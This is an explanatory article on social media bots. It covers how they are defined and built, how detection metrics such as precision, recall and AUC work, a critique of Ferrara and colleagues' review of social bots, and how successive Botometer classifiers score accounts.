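# Social bots: how automated accounts are detected on social media, and what detection can and cannot show

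## What is a social bot, and how is a bot detector judged?

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, at least in part, and that posts and interacts with people. Some social bots, such as accounts that post earthquake warnings, disclose that they are automated. Others use a name and photograph to pose as a person who does not exist, and join arguments about elections. Since about 2010, researchers have written programs to find social bots, mostly on Twitter (now X), and have used them to estimate how much of a political debate comes from bots. These estimates depend on what the researcher counts as a bot and how often the program misclassifies accounts.

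### How software runs an account

Social bots usually operate through a platform's API (application programming interface), which lets outside programs read the platform's data or post to it. Grimme, Preuss and colleagues (2017), in *Social Bots*, built a working Twitter bot this way in about 30 lines of code. One part, the listener, registered for certain hashtags or topics and received a share of the matching posts in real time. For each post it received, a second part, the actuator, sent a reply to the post's author. This bot only greeted people, but with political slogans in place of the greeting, the same code would send them to people who used a given hashtag. Grimme and colleagues estimated that a moderately experienced developer could program the bot in under an hour. Most of the effort went into setting up the account and its API access, which an operator could do anonymously with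 a fake email address and an untraceable phone number.

A bot this simple is easy to recognise, because its replies arrive instantly, at any hour, and have little to do with what the other person wrote. So the same researchers describe a second design that follows a day-night cycle, posts no more than a person plausibly would, and pauses for varying lengths of time. It gains an audience by following strangers, many of whom follow back.

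An operator can also automate an account without programming. Scheduling services such as Buffer or IFTTT ("If This Then That") let anyone queue posts, or share a link whenever a website publishes an article. An operator who can program can avoid the API by writing a program that controls a web browser, loading the platform's pages and simulating clicks. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, permit automation through the API within limits. An account may post weather data or a news feed automatically, but it may not "like" posts automatically, and it needs X's written approval before sending AI-written replies. X can permanently suspend an account for scripting the website, but the operators researchers most want to find are the least likely to care about the rules.

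An outsider can see only an account's profile (name, description, language, date of creation), its posts and their timing, and its connections, meaning whom it follows, mentions and reposts. *The Rise of Social Bots*, a survey of the field by Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2015), lists much the same information as the basis for detection. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) points out that academics lack the IP addresses, sign-in emails and browser fingerprints (technical details that help to identify a particular browser) available to platforms. Platforms can also ask for evidence that a person is using the account. In October 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was asking suspected bots for a selfie video, or for a face or fingerprint scan on the user's device. A researcher outside the company has to infer the software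 from traces that a person who schedules posts in advance can also leave.

### Bots, cyborgs, sockpuppets and sybils

The word "bot" has had several meanings. In the 1990s it covered, among other things, the crawlers that index web pages for search engines. Security researchers in the 2000s used it for a computer that malware had taken over, and called a network of such computers a botnet. A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, usually in its own window or app. These meanings are still confused with one another. Gorwa and Guilbeault give the example of reports that bots produce more than half of all web traffic. Papers on social media bots occasionally cite this figure, although the bots it covers are mostly crawlers and similar programs that never talk to anyone.

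On social media itself, the accounts that people call bots, or mistake for bots, fall roughly into these kinds:

| Account | What it is | Automated? | Deceptive? | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bot | Software posts and interacts with people, with or without human help | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Openly labelled bot | A social bot whose profile states that it is one | Yes | No | Rarely |
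| Spam account | Pushes advertising or harmful links in bulk | Usually | Sometimes | Usually |
| Cyborg | Mixes automated and human activity | Partly | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Sockpuppet | A person posts by hand under an invented identity | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Paid troll | A person posts for a paying government or client, often through sockpuppets | No | Usually | Usually |
| Sybil | One of many false identities under a single attacker's control | Often | Yes | Yes |

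Some platforms have official labels for automated accounts. X requires automated accounts that use its API to show an "Automated" label, say in their profile who operates them, and link to a human-managed account. Reddit began showing an "[App]" label on the profiles of permitted automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). If operators comply with these rules, their accounts can be identified without a detector.

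"Sybil" comes from network security, where it means a false node in a network. A 2011 conference paper on "socialbots", written as one word, treated them as adversaries of this sort that use fabricated identities to infiltrate real people's networks. Social scientists tend to write "social bot" as two words and mean something looser. Many authors ignore this fine distinction. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016), the paper on the Indiana University detector now called Botometer, treats "social bots or sybil accounts" as one thing. Strictly, though, "sybil" refers to who controls the identities, so a sybil account could be run by a typist the attacker hired rather than by software.

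Journalists have blurred the line between software and people even more. The Internet Research Agency, a company outside St Petersburg, reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted pro-Russian material under fabricated profiles, and the press used "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. Academics blur the line too. Gorwa and Guilbeault mention an online experiment whose "bots" were accounts the experimenter ran by hand. They propose reserving "social bot" for automated accounts and "sockpuppet" for hand-run ones. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a literature review, likewise does not count human spammers and trolls as social bots, however malicious they are.

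The remaining category, the cyborg, has no precise definition. The usual one, from a 2010 paper, is a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", which doesn't specify how much assistance is enough. A broadcaster's account may post every new article automatically while an editor checks it occasionally. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) found that celebrities use bot-like tools to manage their fans. In the 2017 British general election, some people volunteered their own profiles for political automation, so software sent posts from real voters' accounts.

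### One account, two verdicts

A retired teacher might post under her own name and photograph and use a scheduling service to share every new article from her party's website, about twenty a day. In the evening, she would type a few replies to friends. Is her account a bot?

Definitions of a social bot differ on whether to include an account whose owner uses a scheduling service to publish twenty posts a day. Under the working definition of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a group at the Atlantic Council that investigates disinformation, the account is not a bot, because a person runs it. GIJN's *How to Identify Bots, Trolls, and Botnets*, a guide for investigative journalists, gives that definition as an account "run by an algorithm, rather than a real person". The account does meet the definition in *Exploring social bots* (2024), which requires only that an account be "automated enough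 to produce content and/or interact with other accounts". Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, would class it as a cyborg, because a person is using a bot to post in bulk.

Everyone in this disagreement knows the facts about the teacher, but they define "bot" differently. For the same reason, two researchers who knew everything about every account in a debate could still report different numbers of bots. According to a review for the Social Science Research Council, the lack of a common definition also makes published findings hard to compare.

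Definitions differ more when they require more than automation. Ferrara and colleagues require that the software try to emulate people. Other definitions include malice, and one from 2018 is simply "malicious automated agents". Ng and Carley collected 18 academic definitions from 2016 to 2024, along with several from industry, and found that automation was the element they all shared. They argue for defining bots by automation alone and judging their use separately, because the same technology can spread health information or disinformation.

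*Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 103 papers and sorted bots by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and by how closely they imitate human behaviour. It found examples of every combination, but used the term "social bot" only for the close imitators. These do not always deceive people. They include Twitter bots that write jokes and are often openly labelled as bots in their profiles.

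It is safer to treat automation, deception and malice as separate properties, since an account can have almost any combination of them. A crude spam bot that posts the same message hundreds of times is automated and malicious, but it deceives nobody. Grimme and colleagues ran 30 bots on Twitter that imitated human habits while distributing harmless content, so those accounts were automated and deceptive but not malicious. A paid troll is deceptive and malicious but not automated. The retired teacher's account is partly automated and neither deceptive nor malicious.

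An account's posting times and connections are mainly evidence about whether it is automated. They are much weaker evidence about whether the person in its profile photo exists, and weaker still about what that person wants.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector of the common kind outputs a number for each account, its bot score. A higher score means that the account looks more like the bots on which researchers trained the detector. To find out how well a detector works, researchers run it on labelled data, which are accounts that someone has already marked "bot" or "human", and compare the scores with the labels. Here are 100 invented accounts, each with one of four possible scores:

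| Bot score | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | **20** | **80** |

Prevalence is the true share of bots among the accounts, which is 20% here. The table also shows why a bot score shouldn't be read as the probability that an account is a bot. Of the 25 accounts with a score of 0.4, three are bots, which is 12% rather than 40%.

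A researcher picks a threshold score and counts every account above it as a bot. Studies most often choose 0.5, according to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the COVID-19 pandemic. At 0.5, the invented detector flags the 24 accounts in the top two rows, of which 16 are bots and 8 are humans. The 8 humans are false positives, and the 4 bots below the threshold are false negatives.

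Recall is the share of all bots that the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 16 of 24, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of humans that the detector flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The last two are easy to confuse. The eight flagged humans are a tenth of all the humans but a third of the flagged accounts, so a reader who sees "10% false positives" may well wrongly think that nine in ten flagged accounts are bots. Precision also falls when bots are rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

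Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 0.7 the detector flags only the top row, 10 bots and 2 humans. Precision rises to 83% and the false positive rate drops to 2.5%, but recall falls to 50%, so the detector misses half the bots. A platform that suspends every account it flags might prefer 0.7, while a researcher who plans to check the flagged accounts by hand might go below 0.5.

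Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this trade-off, because it is 88% at both thresholds. It can also be high for a useless detector when most accounts are human. A program that labeled all 100 accounts human would be 80% accurate but find no bots. Researchers often include such a program in their tests as a baseline, as in *MAG-Bot* (2026), where its recall was zero.

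The remaining measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, with a tie counting as half. The 20 bots and 80 humans make 1,600 possible pairs. The bot scores higher in 1,362 of them and ties in 172, so the AUC is (1,362 + 86) / 1,600, or about 0.9. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. An AUC of 0.9 means the detector ranks accounts well, but one-third of the accounts it flags at the usual threshold of 0.5 are human.

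## What did Ferrara and colleagues say in "The Rise of Social Bots"?

"The Rise of Social Bots" is a review article written at Indiana University by the computer scientists Emilio Ferrara, Onur Varol, Clayton Davis, Filippo Menczer and Alessandro Flammini. They posted a first version online in July 2014 and published the final one in July 2016 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. They spend most of the article arguing, from earlier studies and press reports, that social bots are dangerous, and then classifying the methods for detecting them.

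Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2016) say that a social bot must be "trying to emulate and possibly alter" people's behaviour, but in practice they use the term for nearly any automated account that posts. Their examples of benign bots include simple news feeds, which do not emulate anyone. They also describe a network of Syrian bots that apparently did not try to pass as people and instead drew attention towards irrelevant posts.

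Ferrara and colleagues divide bots by purpose. Benign bots collect news or answer customers' questions, while harmful ones spread rumours, spam, malware or slander. Benign bots can still do damage. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, false accusations circulated widely on Twitter, and they attribute this mostly to bots that retweeted posts without checking them.

Ferrara and colleagues worry mainly that bots can make a message look popular and widely endorsed, whether or not it is true. They are less worried about bots spreading falsehoods, since people did that before there were bots. Someone who sees a claim from ten accounts may take it for the opinion of ten people. This matters only if bots push a message, real people mistake the bots for people, and those people then change what they believe or do as a result. The review has fairly good evidence for the first two, but thin evidence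 for the third.

### The 2010 US midterm elections

The best-documented political case comes from Truthy, a system that Menczer, Flammini and others at Indiana built before the 2010 midterms to catch astroturf, meaning campaigns that pose as spontaneous public support but are run by one person or organisation. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. Truthy took a sample of about 305 million tweets from September and October 2010, kept those containing political keywords, and picked out "memes", which were hashtags, links, usernames or phrases that came up repeatedly within an hour. For each meme it drew a network of accounts, linking two accounts whenever one retweeted or mentioned the other. The most telling sign of astroturf was the same pairs of accounts retweeting and mentioning each other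 again and again, because this happens when a few accounts are pushing a meme, whereas a meme that spreads by itself is passed on once or twice by many people.

Truthy found about ten bot accounts attacking Chris Coons, the Democratic Senate candidate in Delaware. The bots posted thousands of tweets linking to a single website. They varied the hashtags and added junk characters to the links to keep Twitter from noticing the duplicates. They also mentioned a few popular users, to whom it would look as if several people were sharing the same news. Most of the accounts traced back to the person who ran the website.

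Ratkiewicz and colleagues also retell a case from the special election for a Massachusetts Senate seat. Nine fake accounts sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a site that smeared the candidate Martha Coakley. The tweets were aimed at users who had shown an interest in the election, and a substantial portion of those users retweeted the link within hours. The link rose to the top of Google's results for her name.

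A handful of accounts deceived people, and in Massachusetts real voters may well have seen the result. But few of the campaigns that Truthy found grew the way a viral meme does, and many never spread at all. Ratkiewicz and colleagues point out that once a campaign catches on, real people spread it and it soon looks like any other popular topic. Truthy was therefore much better placed to find the failures, so its findings don't show that such campaigns usually fail.

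The same problem affects the accuracy of its classifier, a program that sorted memes into astroturf and legitimate. The researchers tested it on 366 memes that they had labelled by hand, 61 of them astroturf. The better version was 92.6% accurate, but calling every meme legitimate would have been 83% accurate. It caught 45 of the 61 astroturf memes and wrongly flagged 11 legitimate ones. The researchers also report 96.4% accuracy after resampling the memes to even out the two groups. In that run, the classifier correctly identified 165 astroturf memes, but the researchers had labelled only 61, so the test must have included copies, and the classifier had probably trained on some of the same memes. Ratkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the scores were also good because failed campaigns leave tiny networks that are easy to classify.

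Ferrara and colleagues write that bots could endanger democracy by influencing election outcomes, and that "this kind of abuse has already been observed". Researchers had observed bots inflating support for candidates and smearing their opponents, but neither case shows that anyone voted differently.

### Cynk and the false Associated Press tweet

The review gives the example of Cynk Technology, a company with no revenue and no assets, whose shares rose about 200-fold in the summer of 2014. According to Ferrara and colleagues, who cite a story on the news site Mashable, bots made it look as if people were discussing the company, trading algorithms picked up the discussion and began "trading heavily", and Cynk reached a value of $5 billion. USC Viterbi's *Tainted Tweets*, a university magazine article that quotes Ferrara, adds that Phillip Kueber built the "army of bots" and puts the damage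 to legitimate investors at over $6 billion.

The US authorities described a different sort of fraud and did not mention social bots. The SEC (2015), the US securities regulator, charged Kueber with hiding his control of Cynk behind straw shareholders, mainly relatives and associates. It had suspended trading before he could sell. According to *Architect Of Offshore Fraud Haven*, a US Department of Justice press release about a related prosecution, investigators heard another man, Gregg Mulholland, admit on a wiretap in May 2014 that he owned all of Cynk's freely tradable shares.

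Trading was also light. Business Insider's *A 'Social Networking' Stock Has Exploded 25,000% In A Few Days* reported that fewer than 100,000 of the 291 million shares changed hands on 9 July 2014, worth less than $1.5 million at the closing price of $14.71. The valuation in the billions comes from multiplying that price by every share in existence. If one group holds all the tradable shares, a little buying can move the price a long way. With so little trading, losses of $6 billion are also very hard to believe.

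Bots may still have tweeted about Cynk. *Cashtag piggybacking* (2018) documents bots on Twitter that exploited the popularity of large companies' shares to draw attention to obscure ones. Detectors classed 71% of a small set of suspicious accounts as bots. This makes it more plausible that bots promoted Cynk, but there is still little evidence that trading algorithms responded to the tweets.

The market clearly reacted to the false Associated Press tweet. On 23 April 2013 the news agency's Twitter account announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell 0.9%, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*, and the whole disturbance lasted about five minutes, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Stocks briefly drop on fake bomb tweet* (2013). The Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automatic trading.

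However, the tweet came from hackers, not a bot. They called themselves the Syrian Electronic Army and had taken over the account. The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged that the group stole passwords and hijacked accounts through spear-phishing, which uses deceptive messages tailored to particular people. Ferrara and colleagues say that hackers were responsible, but they still list the episode among the dangers of social bots. It is evidence that markets react to Twitter when a trusted news agency with nearly two million followers appears to report an attack. An unknown account with a made-up name would have to gain that trust some other way, perhaps by joining other accounts to look like a crowd. The review's other market example, the "flash crash" of May 2010, is weaker still. It involved high-frequency trading programs, and Ferrara and colleagues concede that nobody knew whether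 those programs used information from social media.

### The Facebook infiltration

The strongest evidence in the review is an experiment in which the researchers ran the bots themselves. *The Socialbot Network*, a 2011 conference paper by Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, describes 102 fake Facebook profiles that they operated for eight weeks. They created the profiles by hand, then used software to post random quotations as status updates and send up to 25 friend requests per profile per day.

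The bots first sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. Over the next six weeks they sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted. The paper gives the acceptance rate for this second group as 54.6%, but its total of 3,055 acceptances leaves 2,079 for the group, or 59%, which The Register (2011) also printed. The rate reached 80% when a bot and a user had many friends in common. "The Rise of Social Bots" cites a later journal article on the experiment and gives slightly higher figures. It says that over 20% of users accepted requests "indiscriminately", and over 60% accepted when they shared at least one contact with the bot.

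"Indiscriminately" is too strong. Random users accepted 22.3% of requests from female profiles and 15.9% of those from male ones, so at least some of them considered who was asking. Shared friends also may not explain the whole jump from 19% to 59%. Among the random users, people with more friends were more likely to accept a stranger. People with many friends are also more likely to appear on someone else's friends list, so the second group probably contained more people who would have accepted anyway. The acceptance rate rose steadily with the number of mutual friends, which suggests that they mattered, but the experiment can't show exactly how much.

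People who accepted a bot's friend request exposed more of their personal information. The researchers could see the email addresses of 2.4% of these people before the experiment and 71.8% afterwards. The bots could also read some details of these people's friends, who had not accepted a request. According to UBC, the researchers' university, the bots collected 46,500 email addresses and 14,500 physical addresses. Facebook's automated defences blocked only 20 of the 102 profiles, and only because users had reported them as spam.

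This is good evidence that bots can befriend people and take their data, but it doesn't show whether bots can persuade them, because the bots posted random quotations and nobody measured what their new friends thought. Ferrara and colleagues mostly conjecture about persuasion. They cite a 2014 study which found that emotions spread between people on social media, and suggest that hidden bots could exploit this, "with unpredictable results".

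### Four ways to find bots

Ferrara and colleagues sort detection methods into three classes and also describe methods that combine them. Methods based on network structure, such as SybilRank, assume that fake accounts connect mostly to each other and have few links to real people. In crowdsourcing, several hired workers judge a profile and the majority decides. This rarely mistakes a real person for a bot, but it is expensive on a large platform, needs some expert judges, and exposes users' information to outsiders. Feature-based methods turn an account's behaviour into numbers, such as the average time between posts or the frequency of verbs, and a machine-learning program learns from labelled examples which numbers are typical of bots. Botometer, which Ferrara and colleagues built, works this way. One combined system, on the Chinese social network Renren, used the company's records of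 what people clicked on. Real users spent more of their time messaging and looking at photos, while fake accounts spent theirs collecting profiles and sending friend requests.

The Facebook experiment casts doubt on detection methods that rely on network structure alone. Some of these methods treat an account as genuine if it interacts with a real user, which works only if real users refuse to interact with strangers.

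A detection method that clears any account linked to a real user will miss bots that make real friends. In the published version of "The Rise of Social Bots", Ferrara and colleagues correctly call these errors false negatives. In the 2015 preprint, they called them false positives and described these as the worst type of error, because a platform would rather miss a bot than suspend a real person. They dropped that remark from the published version but still seem to hold the preference, since they call a false positive rate near zero "very desirable" for a platform. A researcher who wants to count bots has no such reason to prefer one error, because a missed bot distorts the total as much as a wrongly flagged human does.

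Ferrara and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how many social bots there were or how much content they produced, and that estimates varied widely. They added that feature-based systems could not yet detect cyborgs or hacked accounts. The hacked Associated Press account, one of their own examples, had years of genuine human activity behind it, so a detector that scored its history would very likely have classified it as human.

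### Two forecasts, ten years later

At the end of the review, Ferrara and colleagues predicted an arms race like the one over email spam, in which better detectors lead to better bots. They thought detectors would be at a disadvantage because they learn from labelled examples, so they can't learn to recognize a new kind of bot until someone has identified it. They expected the race to end only when early detection made deception no longer worth the effort.

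Events up to 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. X's rules now cover AI-written replies, and the company has begun asking suspected bots for proof that a person is using the account. A platform has little reason to ask users for such proof if their behaviour already shows whether they are bots. The checks could also make deception more expensive, as Ferrara and colleagues hoped, because an operator with a thousand accounts would have to pass a thousand checks.

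The other forecast was that people might come to "navigate a world populated mostly by bots", where machines talk mainly to other machines. Ferrara and colleagues put this cautiously and gave no date. It is hard to say whether it has come true, because "mostly" could refer to accounts, posts or conversations. A small number of very active bots could write most of the posts on a platform where nearly all the accounts belong to people. Testing the forecast would also require a count of social bots that researchers with different definitions could accept. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had an exact count, and this is still true.

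The authors also wanted bots and humans to be able to recognise each other, which the labels on X and Reddit now partly allow.

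## How does a classifier such as Botometer score an account?

*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes the classifier behind Botometer's early versions. Suppose someone runs it on the retired teacher's account, which shares about twenty party articles a day through a scheduling service and adds a few typed replies in the evening.

### From an account to 1,150 numbers

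The system downloads up to 200 of the teacher's most recent public posts and up to 100 recent posts by other people that mention her. At her pace, 200 posts cover less than ten days, so the score mostly reflects her recent activity. Varol and colleagues chose these limits because Twitter restricted how fast outsiders could collect data, and they acknowledge that such a small sample adds noise.

A program then converts her profile and these posts into 1,150 numbers, called features, which fall into six classes:

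| Class | What the features measure | What they might pick up here |
|---|---|---|
| User | Age of the account, posts per hour, digits in the name, default picture or not | A real photograph, but a high and steady output |
| Friends | Age, language and popularity of the accounts she retweets or mentions, and of those that retweet or mention her | Mostly other party supporters |
| Network | Shape of the networks that retweets, mentions and shared hashtags form | Many links to one source, the party |
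| Timing | Gaps between consecutive posts, retweets and mentions | Regular gaps by day, irregular ones in the evening |
| Content | Length of posts, variety of words, frequency of verbs, adjectives and so on | Headlines rather than conversation |
| Sentiment | How happy or excited the words are, and which emoticons appear | The mood of the party's website more than her own |

The system has so many features partly because it summarises many of its measurements in eight ways. For the gaps between posts, it calculates the shortest, longest, median and mean gap, the standard deviation, two measures of the distribution's shape, and the entropy, which is low when the gaps are nearly always the same length. Many features overlap, and the ten most informative were enough for an AUC of 0.9. None of the features measures the quality of a post, so a thoughtful reply and a nonsensical one can have similar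 feature values if their length, grammar and mood are similar.

### A hundred decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. In a made-up example, the first question might be whether the account posts more than fifteen times a day. If it does, the next question might be whether the gaps between posts are nearly equal. If it doesn't, the next question might be whether the account still has the default picture. Every path through the tree ends in a label of "bot" or "human".

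A training program chooses these questions by trying many of them on the labelled accounts and keeping the one that best separates bots from humans. Varol and colleagues measured the separation with Gini impurity, which for a group with a share p of bots is 2p(1 − p). It is 0.5 when half the group are bots and 0 when the group is all bots or all humans. Suppose there are 50 bots and 50 humans, and the question about fifteen posts a day puts 40 bots and 10 humans on one side and 10 bots and 40 humans on the other. The impurity falls from 0.5 for the whole group to 0.32 on each side. The program then looks for the best next question within each group, and so on down the tree.

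A single tree tends to fit the quirks of the accounts it was trained on. A random forest reduces this problem by combining many trees, each grown from a different random sample of the labelled accounts and limited at each question to a random selection of features. The trees then make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees, after finding that a forest did better than single trees and two other standard methods.

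The bot score is the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. If 62 of the 100 trees classify the teacher's account as a bot, it scores 0.62. The trees are not independent, because they are all trained on the same labelled accounts. If those accounts include hardly any people who schedule their posts, most of the trees may misclassify the teacher's account for the same reason.

### How well the 2017 classifier worked

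Varol and colleagues first trained the classifier on an older collection of about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. Its compilers had caught the bots with honeypots, accounts that posted meaningless messages and so were unlikely to attract human followers. Varol and colleagues tested the classifier with five-fold cross-validation, in which they split the labelled accounts into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. The AUC was 0.95. Davis and colleagues had reported the same figure for the tool in 2016, and warned that it probably overestimated current performance because the training data were old.

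Varol and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They collected about 14 million active English-language accounts over three months from October 2015, scored them all, and randomly picked 300 from each tenth of the scale, 3,000 in total. They and four volunteers then labelled each of these accounts "human", "bot" or "undecided" based on its public profile. The annotators had examples but no precise rules, and spent a little over half a minute per account.

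When two annotators labelled the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since two people who both say "human" most of the time will often match even if they are guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could. A kappa of 0 means agreement was no better than chance, and 1 means it was perfect. The annotators' kappa was 0.41, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement and that they exceeded it by 17 percentage points out of a possible 42.

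The annotators agreed with the classifier slightly more often (79%) than with each other, so Varol and colleagues seem generous when they conclude that the results "suggest high confidence in the annotation process".

On the newly labelled accounts, the AUC of the original classifier fell from 0.95 to 0.85. Even 0.85 may be too high, because the researchers had dropped the accounts marked "undecided", which were presumably among the hardest to classify. They then retrained the classifier on the old and new accounts together and got an AUC of 0.94, but the test accounts now included the old honeypot bots, which are easy to recognise. When the researchers trained and tested on the new accounts alone, the AUC was 0.89, which is a better guide to how well the method handles newer bots. The scores of the old bots clustered around 0.9, those of the new bots around 0.6, and those of humans in both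 collections around 0.1.

At the threshold that gave the best accuracy, the classifier labelled 15% of human accounts as bots (false positives) and missed 11% of bots (false negatives). These rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so some of the errors may be the annotators'. The original classifier was most reliable for low scores. Its classifications matched the labels more than 90% of the time for scores below 0.4, between 60% and 80% of the time for scores from 0.4 to 0.8, and somewhat over 70% of the time for higher scores.

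Varol and colleagues examined a sample of the classifier's errors. It tended to mistake people for bots if other apps posted on their behalf, or if they were unusually active and retweeted a lot. It also had trouble with organisations and promoters, whose accounts several people and tools may share, and with people who tweet in more than one language. The teacher could easily be a false positive for either of the first two reasons, if the researcher considers her human. For multilingual users, the team added a second score that ignores every feature that depends on language.

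### Version 3 and the complete automation probability

Version 2, which replaced the original in May 2016, had the same number of features but added the newly labelled accounts to the training data. Version 3, from May 2018, was partly an attempt to stop people misreading the scores. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) reports that users commonly took a score of 0.3 to mean that the account had a 30% chance of being a bot, or that it was 30% automated. An explanation on the website did not help much. The website had probably encouraged the mistake, because it displayed scores as percentages in 2016.

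Version 3 displayed scores on a scale from 0 to 5 instead. The team also calibrated the scores, adjusting them so that about 70% of the training accounts with a calibrated score of 0.7 are bots. But roughly half of the training accounts were bots, a much higher share than on Twitter, so a calibrated score overstates the chance that a randomly chosen Twitter account is a bot.

To correct for this, Yang and colleagues introduced the "complete automation probability", or CAP, which uses Bayes' theorem. If S is the account's score, then

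P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) / (P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × P(human))

P(S | bot) is how common the score S is among bots, and P(S | human) is how common it is among humans. The team estimated both by fitting smooth curves to the scores of the training accounts. P(bot) is the prior, the chance that an account is a bot before considering its score. They set it to 0.15, the upper end of Varol and colleagues' estimate that 9–15% of Twitter accounts were bots.

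The prior has a large effect on the estimated chance that an account is a bot. Suppose a score is five times as common among bots as among humans. If half of all accounts were bots, an account with this score would have an 83% chance of being a bot. With a prior of 0.15, the chance is (5 × 0.15) / (5 × 0.15 + 0.85), or 47%.

This is an improvement because it answers the question users were asking. However, its accuracy depends on the prior, which came from an earlier version of the same classifier and can't be right for every group of accounts. In the example above, the chance would be 21% in a group where one account in twenty is a bot, and 77% in a group where two in five are. Yang and colleagues accept that a set of suspicious accounts calls for a higher prior. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) objects that anyone using such a tool to measure how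 common bots are must first assume how common they are.

The name "complete automation probability" (CAP) is misleading. Botometer's definition of a bot includes partly automated accounts, and some of the bots in its training data are fake followers that researchers bought from companies. The CAP is therefore closer to the probability that an account would be labeled a bot in similar data than to the probability that it is fully automated.

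Version 3 also had more kinds of bots in its training data, and new features to detect them. Some compared an account's time zone with those of its followers, since an account that claims to be in New York but has most of its followers on Moscow time is suspicious. Others were meant to detect deleted posts. If an account appears to have averaged one tweet a day for five years but has posted 500 a day for the last two days, it may have been posting at that rate before and deleting the tweets. Twitter later stopped supplying the time zone and some of the language data, and Botometer went from 1,209 features to 1,160.

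### Version 4's specialised classifiers

Classifiers still did worse on bots unlike those they were trained on, as the 2017 test had shown. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers*, investigated this by training forests on one collection of accounts and testing them on another. Humans scored low in almost every collection, but bots from an unfamiliar collection often scored low too, so recall fell more than precision.

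According to Botometer's developers, people on Twitter behave in fairly similar ways, whereas each kind of bot is unusual in its own way. Traditional spam bots stand out by their use of adjectives, because they post praise for products, and fake followers by following far more accounts than follow them. Versions 1 to 3 put all of these into a single "bot" category. Version 3 was trained on more than 67,000 labelled accounts, so a few hundred examples of a new kind of bot had little influence on the questions in its decision trees.

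Version 4 kept the general forest and added several specialised ones, each trained on one kind of bot and an equal number of humans. To score an account, the system runs all the forests and uses the most confident result. A specialised forest's confidence is its score, while the general forest's is one minus its score, because the system uses the general forest to recognise humans.

Suppose the general forest scores an account 0.3, the fake-follower forest scores it 0.85, and the others score it below 0.5. The general forest's confidence that the account is human is 0.7, which is lower than 0.85, so the account gets the fake-follower forest's score of 0.85. If the fake-follower forest had scored it 0.6, the account would have got the general forest's score of 0.3. This rule pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale. It also lets the team add a forest for a new kind of bot without retraining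 the others.

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues compared the new design with version 3 on six test collections. On average, recall doubled from 42% to 84% and precision rose from 52% to 64%. But the collections overlap. One consists entirely of humans from another collection and bots from a third. Two contain bots that were also in the training data, although the new design still beat version 3 on those two when the researchers left these bots out of training. When they combined the collections and removed duplicates, recall rose only from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%. Three-quarters of the bots in the combined set came from a single collection of accounts that tweeted about stocks, so this test isn't balanced. The new design seems to find more unfamiliar bots, but how many more depends heavily on the test.

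Before releasing version 4, the team added most of the test accounts to its training data. That version had an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation, which measures how well it sorts accounts from the collections it was trained on. The website also began to report a separate score for each of six kinds of bot: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, astroturf, financial bots and "others". Someone who looked up the teacher's account could then at least see which kind it resembled.

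### BotometerLite

Botometer was also slow because it needed each account's posts and mentions. Twitter let a program with one API key fetch these for at most 43,200 accounts a day, so a study of a million accounts would have taken more than three weeks. In *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) built a classifier that uses only the profile and could check 8.6 million accounts a day. It was later released as BotometerLite. Each tweet a researcher downloads includes a copy of its author's profile at that moment, so BotometerLite can also score accounts from old archives, including some that no longer exist.

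It uses 20 features, such as the number of followers, the length of the profile description, and the average posting rate since the account was created. One feature measures whether the screen name looks random. The researchers collected over two million screen names and calculated how often each pair of characters occurs side by side, so a name made up of rare pairs looks more like a program generated it.

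They also found that more training data could make the classifier worse, because people had labelled the collections by different standards. Some collections contradicted each other so badly that a forest trained on one did worse than random guessing when tested on another. The team tried all 247 usable combinations of eight collections and chose one that left out three.

On four collections outside the training data, the chosen classifier had AUCs of 0.99, 0.99, 0.68 and 0.60. The last is not much better than guessing. These figures are slightly too favourable, because the researchers had used the four collections to help choose the classifier. The best threshold was 0.48 in cross-validation but 0.32 on the outside collections, so a researcher who used 0.48 on new accounts would miss many of the bots.

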